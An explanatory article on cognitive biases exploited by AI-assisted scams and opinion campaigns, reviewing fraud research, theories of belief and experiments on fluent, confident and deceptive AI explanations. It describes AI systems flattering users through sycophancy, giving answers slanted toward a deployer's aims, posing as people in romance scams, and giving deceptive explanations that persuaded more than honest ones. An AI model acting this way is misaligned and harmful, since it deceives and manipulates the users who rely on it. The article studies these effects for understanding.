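# Cognitive biases exploited by AI-driven scams and opinion influence

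## What cognitive biases are and how scams and opinion campaigns use them

A cognitive bias is a systematic tendency to judge or decide in a way that departs from what the evidence supports. People believe a claim more readily when it reads smoothly, when an expert seems to endorse it, when it fits what they already think, or when the person making it is kind to them. Swindlers and propagandists relied on these tendencies for centuries before computers existed. They can now also use conversational systems, which are software that talks with people in text or speech. These systems nearly always run on a large language model (LLM), a program that has learned to write from enormous quantities of text. They can write polished, expert-sounding, friendly messages at very little cost. It is much less clear which biases are responsible when someone loses money or changes their mind after reading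 those messages.

### Shortcuts that fail in predictable ways

Many biases come from heuristics, mental shortcuts that usually work but fail in predictable conditions. *Judgment under uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) gives a classic example, in which people judge an object's distance partly by how sharply they see it. The rule is sensible because farther objects in any given scene look blurrier. However, people often overestimate distances in haze and underestimate them in very clear air. Individual guesses vary, but anyone who knows the weather can predict whether they will tend to be too high or too low.

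Predictable errors are more useful to a swindler than random ones, because the swindler can supply a cue without the thing it normally indicates, such as a police uniform without the officer or a bank's logo without the bank. *The psychology of scams* (2009), a study by University of Exeter psychologists for the Office of Fair Trading, the British consumer regulator, takes the general point from decision theory, where anyone who departs systematically from rational choice is open to exploitation. According to the study, everybody uses rules of thumb because nobody could compare every possible purchase in a modern economy, and these rules carry a modest risk of falling for a scam. It therefore does not conclude that victims are stupid.

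Giving up the shortcuts would also have a downside. The behavioural scientist Carsten De Dreu points out in Knowable Magazine's *The sucker's dilemma* (2026) that people who are too afraid of being the sucker may never start to cooperate, and so miss the gains of mutual trust.

### The biases, and where the list comes from

Much of the usual list comes from the psychologist Robert Cialdini, who went undercover to study how salespeople get others to say yes. *The Science of Persuasion*, a page from Cialdini's organisation Influence at Work, now lists seven principles: reciprocity, scarcity, authority, consistency, liking, social proof and unity (a sense of shared identity).

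*Understanding scam victims* (Stajano and Wilson, 2011) draws seven principles from real scam techniques: distraction, obedience to authority, following the herd, the victim's own dishonesty, kindness, "need and greed", and time pressure. Frank Stajano is a computer security researcher, and Paul Wilson is a conjuror who co-presented *The Real Hustle*, a BBC programme that re-created hundreds of scams on unsuspecting people, filmed them with hidden cameras and then returned their money. Stajano and Wilson acknowledge that their work began as a television show and not as a controlled experiment. They do not think the exact list matters much, since other researchers have divided the same behaviour a little differently. Authority and social proof (following the herd) appear in their list, in Cialdini's and in the Exeter team's. Others have since tried to merge the lists, and *Human Cognition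 Through the Lens of Social Engineering Cyberattacks* describes one attempt that reduces them to five principles.

Greed, fear, pain and loneliness appear in these lists, but they are motives rather than biases. They matter here because, as the Exeter team argue, a strong motive leads people to examine a message less closely and rely on simpler rules of thumb. The biases below come from Cialdini, the fraud research, and the wider psychology of judgement and communication.

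Processing fluency is how easily a person takes in a message, and easy messages tend to feel truer. In the related illusory truth effect, a statement seems truer to someone who has seen it before. Obvious errors used to give many scam emails away, but security researcher Jaron Mink says in ASU News' *How scammers hack your brain and how to protect yourself* (2026) that scammers can now make far more convincing material for less. In politics, repetition probably matters more than polish, because a rumour no longer sounds strange once a reader has seen it several times.

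Authority bias is the tendency to give a claim extra weight because its source seems expert or official. In one scam that Stajano and Wilson describe, a fake policeman pretends to arrest a customer in a jewellery shop and takes the necklace and the cash as evidence, and the jeweller thanks him. Opinion campaigns can use the same bias by attributing a health rumour to a professor or an institute.

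People also say yes more easily to those they like, and feel obliged to return what they receive. Influence at Work lists similarity, compliments and cooperation as the main sources of liking. Romance scammers use liking and reciprocity together. AARP's *7 Tactics Criminals Use to Perpetrate Scams Against You* describes how the scammer shares a small secret, asks for one in return, and moves on to more intimate ones until the exchange feels like closeness or even love. A political operator can do much the same by chatting for weeks in a hobby group before bringing up an election.

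Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. Someone who has half decided that a prize is real will look for signs that it is. The Exeter researchers found that some victims avoided mentioning the offer to family or friends, almost as if they feared what they would say. Opinion campaigns often target existing suspicions, so a voter who distrusts a candidate needs little evidence to believe the next bad story about them.

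Social proof is taking other people's apparent behaviour or opinion as evidence of what is right. The street card game three-card monte depends on it, since most of the excited players around the table are accomplices. Stajano and Wilson connect the same principle to the manipulation of opinion through "sock puppets" (several accounts that one person runs to look like several people who agree) and "astroturfing" (fake identities that simulate grass-roots support).

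Urgency and scarcity push people to decide before they have checked what they are told. Stajano and Wilson give the example of a phishing email that threatens to close a customer's bank account unless they confirm their password immediately. Opinion campaigns can apply the same pressure with messages such as "Share this before they delete it."

Commitment is the tendency to stay consistent with what one has already said or done. In a well-known study described by Influence at Work, homeowners who had earlier accepted a small card in their window were four times as likely to agree to an ugly road-safety billboard on their lawn. An opinion campaign can use the same tendency by starting with a harmless petition and asking for more later. Sunk cost is a related bias in which people carry on because stopping would mean admitting that the money they have spent is gone. The old "Nigerian" advance-fee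 fraud exploits it by asking victims to pay one unexpected expense after another to get a promised fortune.

All of these depend on the truth-default, the habit of assuming that others are honest unless something triggers doubt. Scammers try to avoid triggering that doubt. Victims interviewed for *Psychological Processes of Telecommunications Fraud* recall that the first contact was ordinary, such as a message from a classmate's account or a call from a shop's customer service. Readers of a political post make a similar assumption when they believe that the name and photograph beside it belong to the person who wrote it.

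Real messages usually combine several of these cues. ASU News analyses a text message about an unpaid road toll that uses four. The sender borrows authority by impersonating the motor vehicle department and a toll programme, creates urgency with a 24-hour deadline, provokes fear by threatening serious consequences, and encourages liking with a helpful tone.

### Persuasion, manipulation, deception and fraud

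The meaning of "manipulation" varies by field. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) notes that it may mean undermining a patient's consent in medicine, tricking voters in politics, and inducing an unintended course of action in law. But writers on AI mostly distinguish it from "rational persuasion" in the same way. Rational persuasion uses evidence and argument that the listener can inspect and then accept or reject, while manipulation gets around the listener's reasoning. *Persuasion and Safety in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) quotes a definition in which the manipulator acts "intentionally and covertly" on people's "decision-making vulnerabilities". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) emphasizes the target's lack of full awareness or understanding.

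Definitions of persuasion, manipulation and deception differ in how the three relate. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) uses "persuasion" for any influence that aims to change a belief or behaviour, so manipulation is one kind of persuasion, and deception, the deliberate causing of false beliefs, is a special case of manipulation. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), persuasion and manipulation overlap but are not equivalent. These differences are mostly about wording, but an invented statistic is hard to classify under any scheme. It is plainly deceptive, yet it works through the listener's reasoning rather than around it, and someone who changes their mind because of it may have reasoned quite well from bad evidence. No bias need be involved apart from the truth-default. A propagandist can also manipulate people using only true stories, by choosing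 the ones that frighten them most.

Fraud is deception for gain, usually money or valuable information. The Office of Fair Trading's definition of a mass-marketed scam also requires that the contact be uninvited. According to the Exeter researchers, a scam fails unless the victim responds. But an opinion campaign can succeed without any observable response from its targets, and it need not contain any falsehoods.

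### Three roles for a conversational system

An LLM can take part in a scam or a campaign in quite different ways, and the biases at stake change with the role.

AI can write messages for a human scammer or propagandist to send. The reader then sees only the text, and AI helps by writing fluently, producing many messages and tailoring them to their readers. Tailoring matters most in spear phishing, where fraudulent messages use details about the individual recipient. In generic phishing, everyone gets the same email.

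AI can also pose as a person. This role suits romance-baiting scams (also called pig butchering), in which the fraudster builds an emotional relationship over weeks and then steers the victim into a fake investment. The back-and-forth conversation gives liking, reciprocity and commitment time to build, and the scam depends on the victim's false belief about who is at the other end. The disguise can extend beyond text, since voice-cloning technology can copy a family member's voice within minutes, according to Scamwatch's *Why anyone can be a victim of a scam*, an Australian government page. The equivalent in opinion campaigns is a fake citizen who replies to people in a comment thread.

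An AI system can also act as a trusted assistant whose answers are slanted. Users know they are asking a machine for help, but not whose aims its answers serve. In *Why do we Trust Chatbots?*, Gulati and Oliver (2026) propose thinking of chatbots as highly skilled salespeople whose objectives come from the organisation that deploys them. They expect authority bias to matter, along with the halo effect, in which people who notice one good quality, such as fluent or polite language, assume others, such as accuracy. Sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter its user, would reinforce confirmation bias. Gulati and Oliver did not test their argument with an experiment, and their evidence does not fully support their claim that deployers' objectives rarely match users' well-being. Still, a company or a government can instruct its chatbot to favour a product or a party.

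These roles can overlap. For example, a bot on a fake bank's website poses as something it is not while behaving as a helpful assistant.

### How studies measure influence

Fraud trials often report a click rate, the share of recipients who follow the link in a message. This rate is easy to collect, but it can be over-interpreted because some people who click go on to hand over a password while others close the page. *We will make you like our research*, which develops a scale of susceptibility to persuasion, describes earlier work that splits falling for a scam into three stages: finding the offer plausible, responding to the scammer, and losing something. A click belongs somewhere around the first two stages, and different psychological mechanisms may matter at each stage.

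Opinion experiments usually ask people how far they agree with a statement on a scale from 0 to 100. The percentage-point effect is the difference in average agreement between people who had the persuasive conversation and a control group who did not. Suppose average agreement rises from 50 to 58 among people who discuss a tax with a chatbot, and from 50 to 53 among people who discuss cooking with one in the same week. The effect is 5 points, not 8, because something else, perhaps the news or answering the question twice, accounts for the other 3. The average does not show whether everyone shifted by 5 points or one person in ten shifted by 50.

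For yes-or-no outcomes many papers give an odds ratio. If a proportion $p$ of a group does something, the odds are $p/(1-p)$, and the odds ratio compares two groups:

$$OR = \frac{p_1/(1-p_1)}{p_2/(1-p_2)}$$

An odds ratio of 1 means no difference between the groups. If 20% of one group click and 10% of the other, the odds are 0.25 and about 0.11, so the odds ratio is 2.25, although the first group is only twice as likely to click. The odds ratio and the relative likelihood differ more when the behaviour is common. Rates of 80% and 60% give an odds ratio of about 2.7, although the first group is only a third more likely to act. Readers who take an odds ratio to mean "times as likely" will therefore exaggerate many results.

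All of these numbers depend on the control group. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average before the study begins, so a later difference larger than chance would produce must come from the treatment. The choice of control group also determines which question the study answers. Researchers can test whether an AI-written email works at all by comparing it with no email, or whether the AI adds anything by comparing it with an email written by a human expert. Neither comparison identifies the bias responsible.

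That last gap is easy to miss because bias cues are fairly simple to find in real messages. Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *PsyScam*, look for psychological techniques in real-world scams, and the ASU News article reports nine such techniques from more than 100,000 scam reports to the Better Business Bureau, an American consumer organisation. Such work shows what scammers do, but it cannot show that a cue is why anyone paid. The Exeter team observed that scammers copy earlier scams and legitimate advertising, so a scammer may include a deadline out of habit. The same cues also appear in genuine communication. *A Multilingual Behavioral Speech Dataset for Vishing and Social Engineering Detection*, which covers scam phone calls, notes that genuine calls can be urgent and official while fraudulent ones can be low-pressure. Hanoch, Wood and colleagues (2026), in *The Scammers’ Psychological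 Warfare*, describe psychological research on the mechanisms scammers use as "just emerging". To show that the deadline in the toll message matters, someone would have to send the same text with and without it to randomly assigned people and count how many in each group pay.

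## Theories of why people believe a fluent machine

Psychologists and communication researchers offer several theories that could help predict the result of that experiment on the toll message. Most of these theories are older than chatbots. They differ on the basic question of whether people believe what they read until something stops them, or check it all the time and usually find nothing wrong. A fluent machine could convince readers in either case, but for different reasons.

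### Believing until something triggers doubt

In his truth-default theory, the communication researcher Timothy Levine holds that people believe messages without deciding to. The possibility of a lie does not occur to them unless something triggers it, such as an obvious motive to lie. *The Brunswik Lens Model*, a paper on deception and autism, describes what happens next. If the trigger is strong enough, people become suspicious and examine the message. They judge it a lie if the signs of deceit pass some threshold, and otherwise they go back to believing.

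Levine's favourite evidence comes from a common laboratory practice in which psychologists have research assistants pose as fellow participants. Levine (2021) reports in *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy* that real participants almost never suspect the assistants, which puts accuracy at spotting this lie close to zero. But when researchers ask people to sort true statements from lies, accuracy averages 54%, where guessing would give 50%, as Levine reports in *When to believe lies*. Asking "Is this email genuine?" itself prompts suspicion, so a quiz on AI-written scams will probably make people look more alert than they are when the same email reaches them at work.

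Suspicion makes people better at catching lies but worse at recognising truths, and Levine finds that the gains and losses average out. This is partly because people judge by manner, which misleads them when a liar is smooth or an honest person is awkward. They do much better when they can check what someone says against facts or consider that person's motives. An LLM can sound smooth and honest whatever the content, so manner should be an even worse guide to a machine's honesty than to a person's.

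On this theory, people already believe a message unless something makes them doubt it, and good prose only removes the spelling mistakes and odd phrases that might have done so. Researchers could test this by sending messages that differ only in polish to people who are not on the lookout for fraud. A flawless message should then get no more replies than an ordinary one, and only conspicuous errors should reduce the number of replies. If belief instead rose with every improvement in the writing, fluency would have to be doing more than removing reasons for doubt.

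Street (2015) doubts that people have a fixed default. On this account, people make the best guess they can from weak information, and "true" is usually the best guess because most people are mostly honest. The best guess should therefore become "false" where lies are common. Levine and Street (2024), in *Lie–truth judgments*, note that the two theories make many of the same predictions about behaviour, even though one describes a passive presumption and the other a weighing of evidence. Their predictions should differ for people who think that most texts from unknown numbers are fraudulent. Street's account implies that these people will lean towards disbelief and ignore some real messages from their bank. Levine, in *Truth Default Theory (TDT)*, reports that he has never seen a lean towards disbelief in his own data, even among suspicious participants.

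### Checking while listening

In *Epistemic Vigilance*, Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) ask those who believe in default trust how people could notice a trigger if they were not already watching for one. They argue that people monitor what others tell them all the time, usually without being aware of it, much as pedestrians on a crowded street track everyone else's path while enjoying the walk. In their account, people start checking a message as they start to understand it, and they accept it if they find no reason for doubt.

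People check whether the source is both competent and benevolent, and they also check the content. To understand a sentence, they call up related beliefs, so they can notice a contradiction with little extra effort. Someone who hears that a supposed doctor is only 22 has to doubt either the speaker or the medical degree.

An experiment by the psychologist Daniel Gilbert seems to support default trust. Participants read statements about the meaning of Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", and then saw a signal telling them whether each was true or false. Distracting them during the signal led them to remember false statements as true, as if they had accepted every statement first and needed effort to reject it. Sperber and colleagues reply that participants had no reason to care what a Monishna was. They point to later experiments by Hasson, Simmons and Todorov (2005), which used statements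 whose falsity would matter, such as "Patrick is a good father", and found no automatic acceptance. If relevance makes the difference, people may be easier to mislead about a distant election that they scroll past than about their own bank account.

Vigilance theory implies that polish should matter much less than plausibility. A beautifully written message should fail if it contradicts something the reader firmly believes, while a false figure about pension law should get past a reader who knows nothing about pensions. Experimenters could test this by varying polish and plausibility separately. Sperber and colleagues also describe how a speaker can win over a vigilant listener by offering reasons or by reminding them of facts they already accept. A chatbot can keep doing this for as long as someone keeps reading, whether its conclusion is true or false.

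Sperber (2013) argues in *Speakers are honest because hearers are vigilant* that people tell the truth largely because vigilant listeners would otherwise catch them. A bad reputation harms someone who deals with the same people every day, but it does little harm to a scammer, because the next victim will see a new name and phone number.

### When a costly cue becomes free

Maynard (2026), in *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse*, accepts that people are vigilant and asks what happens if they are watching for the wrong things. A person usually has to know a complicated subject well to speak fluently about it, and has to spend time to give patient, tailored help, so fluency and helpfulness are informative when they come from a person. An LLM produces both easily, whether or not the content is right. Maynard calls these qualities "honest non-signals". The fluency is real, but it does not indicate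 the knowledge it would in a human.

Maynard argues that people discount advertising more readily than a chatbot's fluency because advertisers have an obvious motive and send everyone the same slogan. A chatbot's answer fits the user's question, appears to have taken effort, and comes from something that earns no commission, although the company behind it may have plenty to gain.

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how a useful cue becomes worthless. For a polished message it reads:

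$$\frac{P(\text{genuine}\mid\text{polished})}{P(\text{fraud}\mid\text{polished})}=\frac{P(\text{genuine})}{P(\text{fraud})}\times\frac{P(\text{polished}\mid\text{genuine})}{P(\text{polished}\mid\text{fraud})}$$

The left side gives the odds that the message is genuine after the reader sees the polish. The first fraction on the right gives the odds before that, and the second gives the strength of the cue. The following numbers are invented. Suppose polished writing appears in 90% of genuine messages and 20% of fraudulent ones. The cue then multiplies the odds that a message is genuine by 0.9/0.2, or 4.5. If four messages in five are genuine, the odds start at 4 to 1 and polish raises them to 18 to 1, so only one polished message in 19 is a fraud.

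If fraudsters use an LLM to write as well as everyone else, polish appears in 90% of both genuine and fraudulent messages. The ratio falls to 1 to 1, so the odds that a polished message is genuine stay at 4 to 1. One polished message in five is now a fraud, but a reader who keeps the old rule still thinks it is one in 19.

The same reader will also wrongly suspect a real landlord who spells badly. Under the old numbers, 10% of genuine messages and 80% of frauds were clumsy, so clumsiness favoured fraud by 8 to 1. Clumsiness is now equally common in both, so it is no longer evidence of fraud. If fraudsters came to write better than honest people, polish would become a slight sign of fraud.

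Some fraudsters may have written badly on purpose, though the example assumes that they could not do better. The computer scientist Cormac Herley argued in *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They Are from Nigeria?* (2012) that an absurd email keeps the scammer from wasting time on people who would back out later, because only the most credulous people reply. If an LLM can handle the replies with little work from the scammer, that reason for writing absurd emails mostly goes away too.

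Maynard describes three other ways an AI system may get past users' vigilance. It can seem warm and competent without having anything at stake. Users can ask it to judge an argument, and so leave the checking to the system. Its training can also make it sycophantic without the scheming that people look for in a flatterer. Maynard expects these effects to be weaker when users have been warned, know the subject, face a high-stakes decision or are comparing several sources. The proposed studies include testing whether hedges and hesitations make people believe an AI answer less, and whether people miss flattery more often when it comes from a machine than from a person.

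Maynard speculates that sophisticated users may be at greater risk because they use AI more, trust themselves to notice errors and are good at finding reasons for what they already believe. He concedes that experience might equally teach them better judgement. The evidence that such users are good at justifying their existing beliefs comes from studies of political reasoning, in which more numerate people were more polarised, and not from studies of AI.

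Maynard acknowledges that nobody has directly tested the hypothesis as a whole. It covers only AI that its makers intend to be helpful, so it leaves out deliberate manipulation. Applying it to fraud also takes care, because Maynard's claims about the machine's apparent lack of motive apply to people who know they are talking to a machine. If a victim does not know that a machine wrote the email, the same words must have the same effect whoever wrote them, and the only change is the one in the Bayes example.

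### Treating the machine as a person, or trusting it because it is not one

Another group of theories concerns how people respond to the machine itself. Reeves and Nass, in *The Media Equation*, argue that people treat computers as they treat other people, for example by being polite to them. Nass and Moon (2000), in *Machines and Mindlessness*, call this behavior mindless, meaning that people apply social rules out of habit. Cues such as language and turn-taking are enough to trigger the habit, even in people who don't believe the computer has feelings.

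In the classic experiment, people who had worked with a computer rated it more kindly when that computer asked for the rating than when a different one did, apparently to spare its feelings. *Self-Guided Web-Based Interventions*, a review of research on conversational agents, lists similar findings that people preferred computers that flattered them and cooperated more with a computer on their own colour-coded team. If the theory holds for chatbots, liking and reciprocity should influence even people who know they are talking to software. A researcher could test reciprocity by having a chatbot do a favour for some users but not others before asking them all for personal details.

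But the classic "computers are social actors" (CASA) result may no longer hold. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, directly replicated the original study and found that participants no longer treated desktop computers as people. Heyselaar suggests that the theory may hold only for emerging technology. A preprint, *Generational differences in the strength of the CASA effect*, reports that the effect has disappeared among people aged 18 to 29 but persists in older adults, particularly those aged 43 to 51, and attributes the difference to familiarity.

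*Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* nevertheless predicts that the theory will apply to LLMs, because they are still emerging and give off richer social cues than a desktop computer. The effect should fade as people get used to chatbots if novelty is responsible, but last if the social cues are. The early evidence is mixed. According to *Talking Past the Machine* (2026), earlier research found that people become less polite to an AI system as a conversation goes on, and faster than they do with other humans. Yet they still judge polite systems more trustworthy, so a system's politeness may keep influencing people well after they stop being polite to it.

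Making a chatbot more human may not always make people trust it more. Gulati and Oliver suggest that a plain text box may do better than a face, because people feel less judged and so disclose more. An experiment comparing the same chatbot with and without a face could show which effect is larger.

The communication scholar S. Shyam Sundar proposes that people rely on a shortcut called the machine heuristic. When they see that they are dealing with a machine, they apply a stereotype of machines as precise, objective and free of personal motives, and so trust its answer. Sundar and Kim (2019), in *Machine Heuristic*, had people book a flight through a chat agent that was either a human or a machine. Those who believed strongly in the stereotype were more willing to give their credit card details to the machine. A fake customer-service bot could exploit this trust.

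The stereotype leaves the programmer out. In *Source orientation in human-computer interaction*, Sundar and Nass (2000) gave all participants the same interaction with a computer but told some that they were dealing with its programmers. The two groups responded differently, so those who weren't told this were probably not thinking of a programmer. People who forget that a human chose the machine's aims have little reason to ask what those aims are.

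Social treatment and the machine heuristic lead to opposite predictions about an "AI-generated" label. The label should make a message more persuasive if people trust machines for their objectivity, especially on matters of fact and calculation, but less persuasive if the message depends on seeming human. It would presumably make a romance scam fail. *Talking to Ourselves Through a Smart Mirror* (2026), a review of research on AI and human judgement, adds that users often ask leading questions and stop once they get a fluent answer. They then mistake their own opinion, repeated by the machine, for independent and objective confirmation.

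### Many arguments or good ones

The social psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo argued in the 1980s that persuasion takes two routes. People who are motivated and able to think about a message follow the central route, where only good arguments persuade them. People who are unmotivated or unable to think about it follow the peripheral route and rely on simple cues, such as an expert's name.

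The length of a case can be one of these cues. In *The Effects of Involvement on Responses to Argument Quantity and Quality* (1984), Petty and Cacioppo gave students either three or nine arguments for a proposal, either all strong or all weak. Only some of the students believed the proposal would affect them personally. For students who did not expect to be affected, nine arguments were more persuasive than three, even when the arguments were weak. Quality mattered much more to students who expected to be affected, and adding weak arguments did not make the case more persuasive to them.

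An LLM can write nine arguments as easily as three, so a large number of arguments is another cue that no longer takes much effort to produce. The theory predicts that padding will work on inattentive readers and fail, or even backfire, on attentive ones. Experimenters can test this by separately varying the number of arguments, their quality and the reader's stake in the subject. Chatbots tend to persuade more when they make more factual claims, but without such a test it is unclear whether people are weighing the claims or merely noticing how many there are.

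This theory implies that people should think carefully when their own money is at stake, yet the Exeter researchers argued that strong motives make fraud victims examine an offer less closely. The theory can explain this because careful thought also requires ability, which panic or a deadline reduces. But the theory may be too flexible. Petty and Cacioppo allow the same feature to act as a cue in one situation and to change how much people think in another, so almost any effect of fluency could fit unless researchers also measure how much people think.

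### How gullible are people?

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier, one of Sperber's co-authors, argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are harder to fool than others suppose, and that they go wrong more often by rejecting good information than by accepting bad information. Political advertising in general elections changes very few votes, and Nazi propaganda worked mainly where antisemitism was already strong. Many people who repeat a wild rumour do not act as if they believed it. For example, of those who said that a Washington pizzeria was holding children captive, one man turned up with a gun, while others left bad reviews online. Maynard accepts that mass persuasion usually fails and presents the Trojan Horse hypothesis as a reason AI might be an exception.

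In *The Social Origins of Folk Epistemology*, Mercier also suggests that confirmation bias is hazardous for someone thinking alone but can work well in an argument, where each side looks for evidence for its own view and the other side finds the flaws. A chatbot that argues back could therefore improve people's judgement, whereas a sycophantic one leaves them reasoning alone while they feel that they have consulted someone.

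Gerd Gigerenzer, a psychologist who studies heuristics, objects to the word "bias". In *The Bias Bias in Behavioral Economics* (2018), he argues that researchers often see biases where people are making sensible inferences. For example, patients react differently to "90% survive this operation" and "10% die", which are logically the same. Doctors tend to choose the first wording when they want to encourage the patient, so the wording gives patients real information. Levine, who draws on Gigerenzer's work, dropped the name "truth bias theory" partly because "bias" sounds like a fault.

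These positions lead to different predictions. If people are gullible, fluent and friendly AI messages should change many people's minds on many subjects, whatever the quality of the arguments. Mercier's view implies that AI will persuade mostly by giving people reasons they find good or by telling them what they already want to believe, and that presenting a weak case well will achieve little. Gigerenzer's view implies that people will stop relying on a cue once it is no longer useful, if they can find out that it isn't.

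Successful scams do not show whether fluency or warmth makes people believe a machine. If one person in a thousand pays, a million messages produce a thousand victims, even though 99.9% of recipients resisted. A better test would hold the arguments constant and vary only the fluency or the warmth.

Gigerenzer and Maynard disagree less than they seem to about the reader in the Bayes example. That reader's rule was a good one when fraudsters wrote badly, as Gigerenzer would insist, and it now misleads, as Maynard fears. It is still unclear how quickly people give up such a rule. Someone who loses money to a well-written email finds out within days or weeks, but someone who accepts an invented statistic about immigration may never find out, and so will keep trusting that kind of writing.

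## Experiments on fluent, confident, warm and flattering answers

People can quite quickly stop relying on a cue if someone tells them each time it misleads them. Statements usually seem truer when their colour makes them easy to read. In *Reversing the Truth Effect* (2007), the psychologist Christian Unkelbach first trained some participants by giving them feedback on statements of which the easy-to-read ones were usually false. These participants then rated new easy-to-read statements as less true than hard-to-read ones. Readers of AI answers seldom get such feedback, so it matters how strong the ordinary effect is and whether AI text produces it.

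### Statements that are easy or familiar

Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that either stood out from the background or nearly blended into it. People judged the more legible statements true slightly more often. This is a clean test of processing fluency because the wording stayed the same and the colour had no bearing on whether a statement was true.

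Rhyme can have a similar effect. McGlone and Tofighbakhsh (2000), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Conjointly (?)*, found that people thought "What sobriety conceals, alcohol reveals" described human behaviour more accurately than "What sobriety conceals, alcohol unmasks". The difference shrank when the experimenters asked people to separate what a saying claims from how well it is put, which suggests that readers can discount style when they remember to.

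The illusory truth effect, in which repetition makes statements seem truer, has a much larger literature. Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino first tested it in *Frequency and the Conference of Referential Validity* (1977). They had students rate the truth of plausible trivia in three sessions, two weeks apart, and ratings rose for the statements repeated across sessions. Dechêne, Stahl and colleagues combined 51 studies in *The Truth About the Truth* (2010) and found that repeated statements scored 0.49 standard deviations higher than new ones in the same session, and 0.39 higher than the same statements had scored the first time. If ratings follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.49 puts the average repeated statement above about 69% of the new ones.

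Repetition can make a false claim seem truer even to people who know the correct answer. In *Knowledge Does Not Protect Against Illusory Truth*, Fazio, Brashier and colleagues (2015) found this effect for the claim that a sari is the pleated skirt worn by Scots, even among people who knew the word "kilt". Repetition also raises belief in false news headlines. It makes a sentence easier to read, but people may also remember having seen the claim and assume that it came from a reliable source.

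These results apply only partly to AI. They mostly concern single sentences that readers have little reason to care about, the objection Sperber and colleagues raised to the Hopi experiment. The effect may also depend on contrast. In *Mix Me a List* (2009), Dechêne and colleagues found that repeated statements seemed truer when they were mixed with new ones, but not when every statement on the list was a repeat. If polish works the same way, it will help an email less once all the other emails are polished too.

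### Confident answers and long explanations

AI experiments seldom vary fluency alone, since a language model writes smoothly in every condition. They more often vary how sure an answer sounds or how much explanation comes with it. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) first tested how well people can judge an AI answer from its explanation. For each question, they recorded the probability that the model internally assigned to its answer. They then showed people the question and the model's explanation, but not that probability, and asked how likely the answer was to be right.

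The researchers compared the two sets of estimates by calculating how often a randomly chosen correct answer got a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1. The models' own probabilities scored between 0.746 and 0.781, depending on the model and the type of question, while people scored about 0.59 or 0.60. The models' probabilities therefore held useful information about which answers were likely to be wrong, but very little of it reached the reader.

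On multiple-choice questions, people also overestimated how often the models were right, but the choice of questions may partly explain this. The researchers chose questions from the whole range of model confidence, and the two models, GPT-3.5 and PaLM2, got only about half of them right. People who expected an ordinary quiz would have been too optimistic even if they had ignored the writing. The choice of questions is a weaker explanation for people's poor score at telling right answers from wrong ones, because that score does not depend on how much they trusted the model overall.

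In a second experiment, 179 people read explanations that opened with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure" and came in three lengths. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34, while the shortest version, at about 9 words, gave only the answer and the degree of certainty. People's confidence rose with each step up in stated certainty and also with length. But the long explanations did not make people better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They scored 0.54 after the long explanations and 0.57 after the shortest. Longer explanations also contain more reasons, so the experiment does not separate the effect of length from that of content.

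People responded sensibly to the hedges. When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the trials in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence, people's estimates of whether the model was right became considerably more accurate. Their own answers did not improve, because most knew little about the subjects. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right in 33% of cases, and the model would have been right in 39%. It is hard to call their deference a bias, since deferring was the better policy for them.

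Hedges help only if a model uses them when it should. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures how often a model guesses on questions it cannot answer correctly. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) reports rates of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) reports 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, also at maximum effort. Someone who has learned from one assistant that an unhedged answer usually reflects knowledge may therefore trust another assistant far too much.

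In three experiments, Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 1,372 people puzzles in which the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong, and let them consult an AI assistant. Hidden instructions made the assistant answer correctly on some puzzles and incorrectly on others. In the first experiment, people's accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than without an assistant when the AI was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Access to the assistant also made people more confident, even after its errors.

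Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender". But if those two figures held generally, an assistant would raise people's average score as long as it was right on more than about 38% of the puzzles, so surrendering would often be a sensible choice. The experiment also cannot show that fluency made people follow the AI, because the assistant wrote well whether it was right or wrong, and nobody received the same answers in clumsy prose.

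Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, get closer to separating manner from content. Each of their 1,192 participants rated 20 headlines or trivia statements from "definitely false" to "definitely true". An AI system then gave a verdict on each one, and participants could revise their rating. Some participants saw only the verdict, and others also saw a reason written by GPT-3. About half of the verdicts were deliberately wrong, and these changed beliefs more when a reason came with them. The deceptive explanations were also more persuasive than the honest ones.

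Honest and deceptive explanations did not differ measurably in length, reading level, sentiment or subjectivity, so those features are unlikely to account for the result. They did differ in content. For a false headline about an event by Planned Parenthood, an American reproductive health organisation, the honest explanation stated only that the organisation had said nothing about it, while the deceptive one described a nationwide bus tour that would stop in Raleigh. Honest denials often lack this kind of detail, which a liar can freely invent. People also found an explanation less credible when its reasons did not support its conclusion, which suggests that they considered the argument as well as the tone.

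One of the printed examples, however, is mislabeled. It treats "The black box in a plane is black" as true and an explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive. Flight recorders are bright orange, so anyone who believed the explanation was right. If several items had the same fault, the experiment would exaggerate the power of deception.

### Where the content changes too

Studies of professional advice usually compare whole answers. In *Objection Overruled!*, Schneiders, Seabrooke and colleagues (2025) showed 288 people legal advice from lawyers and from an LLM. People who did not know the source were more willing to act on the LLM's advice, while those who knew it were about equally willing to act on either. The LLM used more complex language and the lawyers used more words, so a simple preference for easy or lengthy text would have favored the lawyers.

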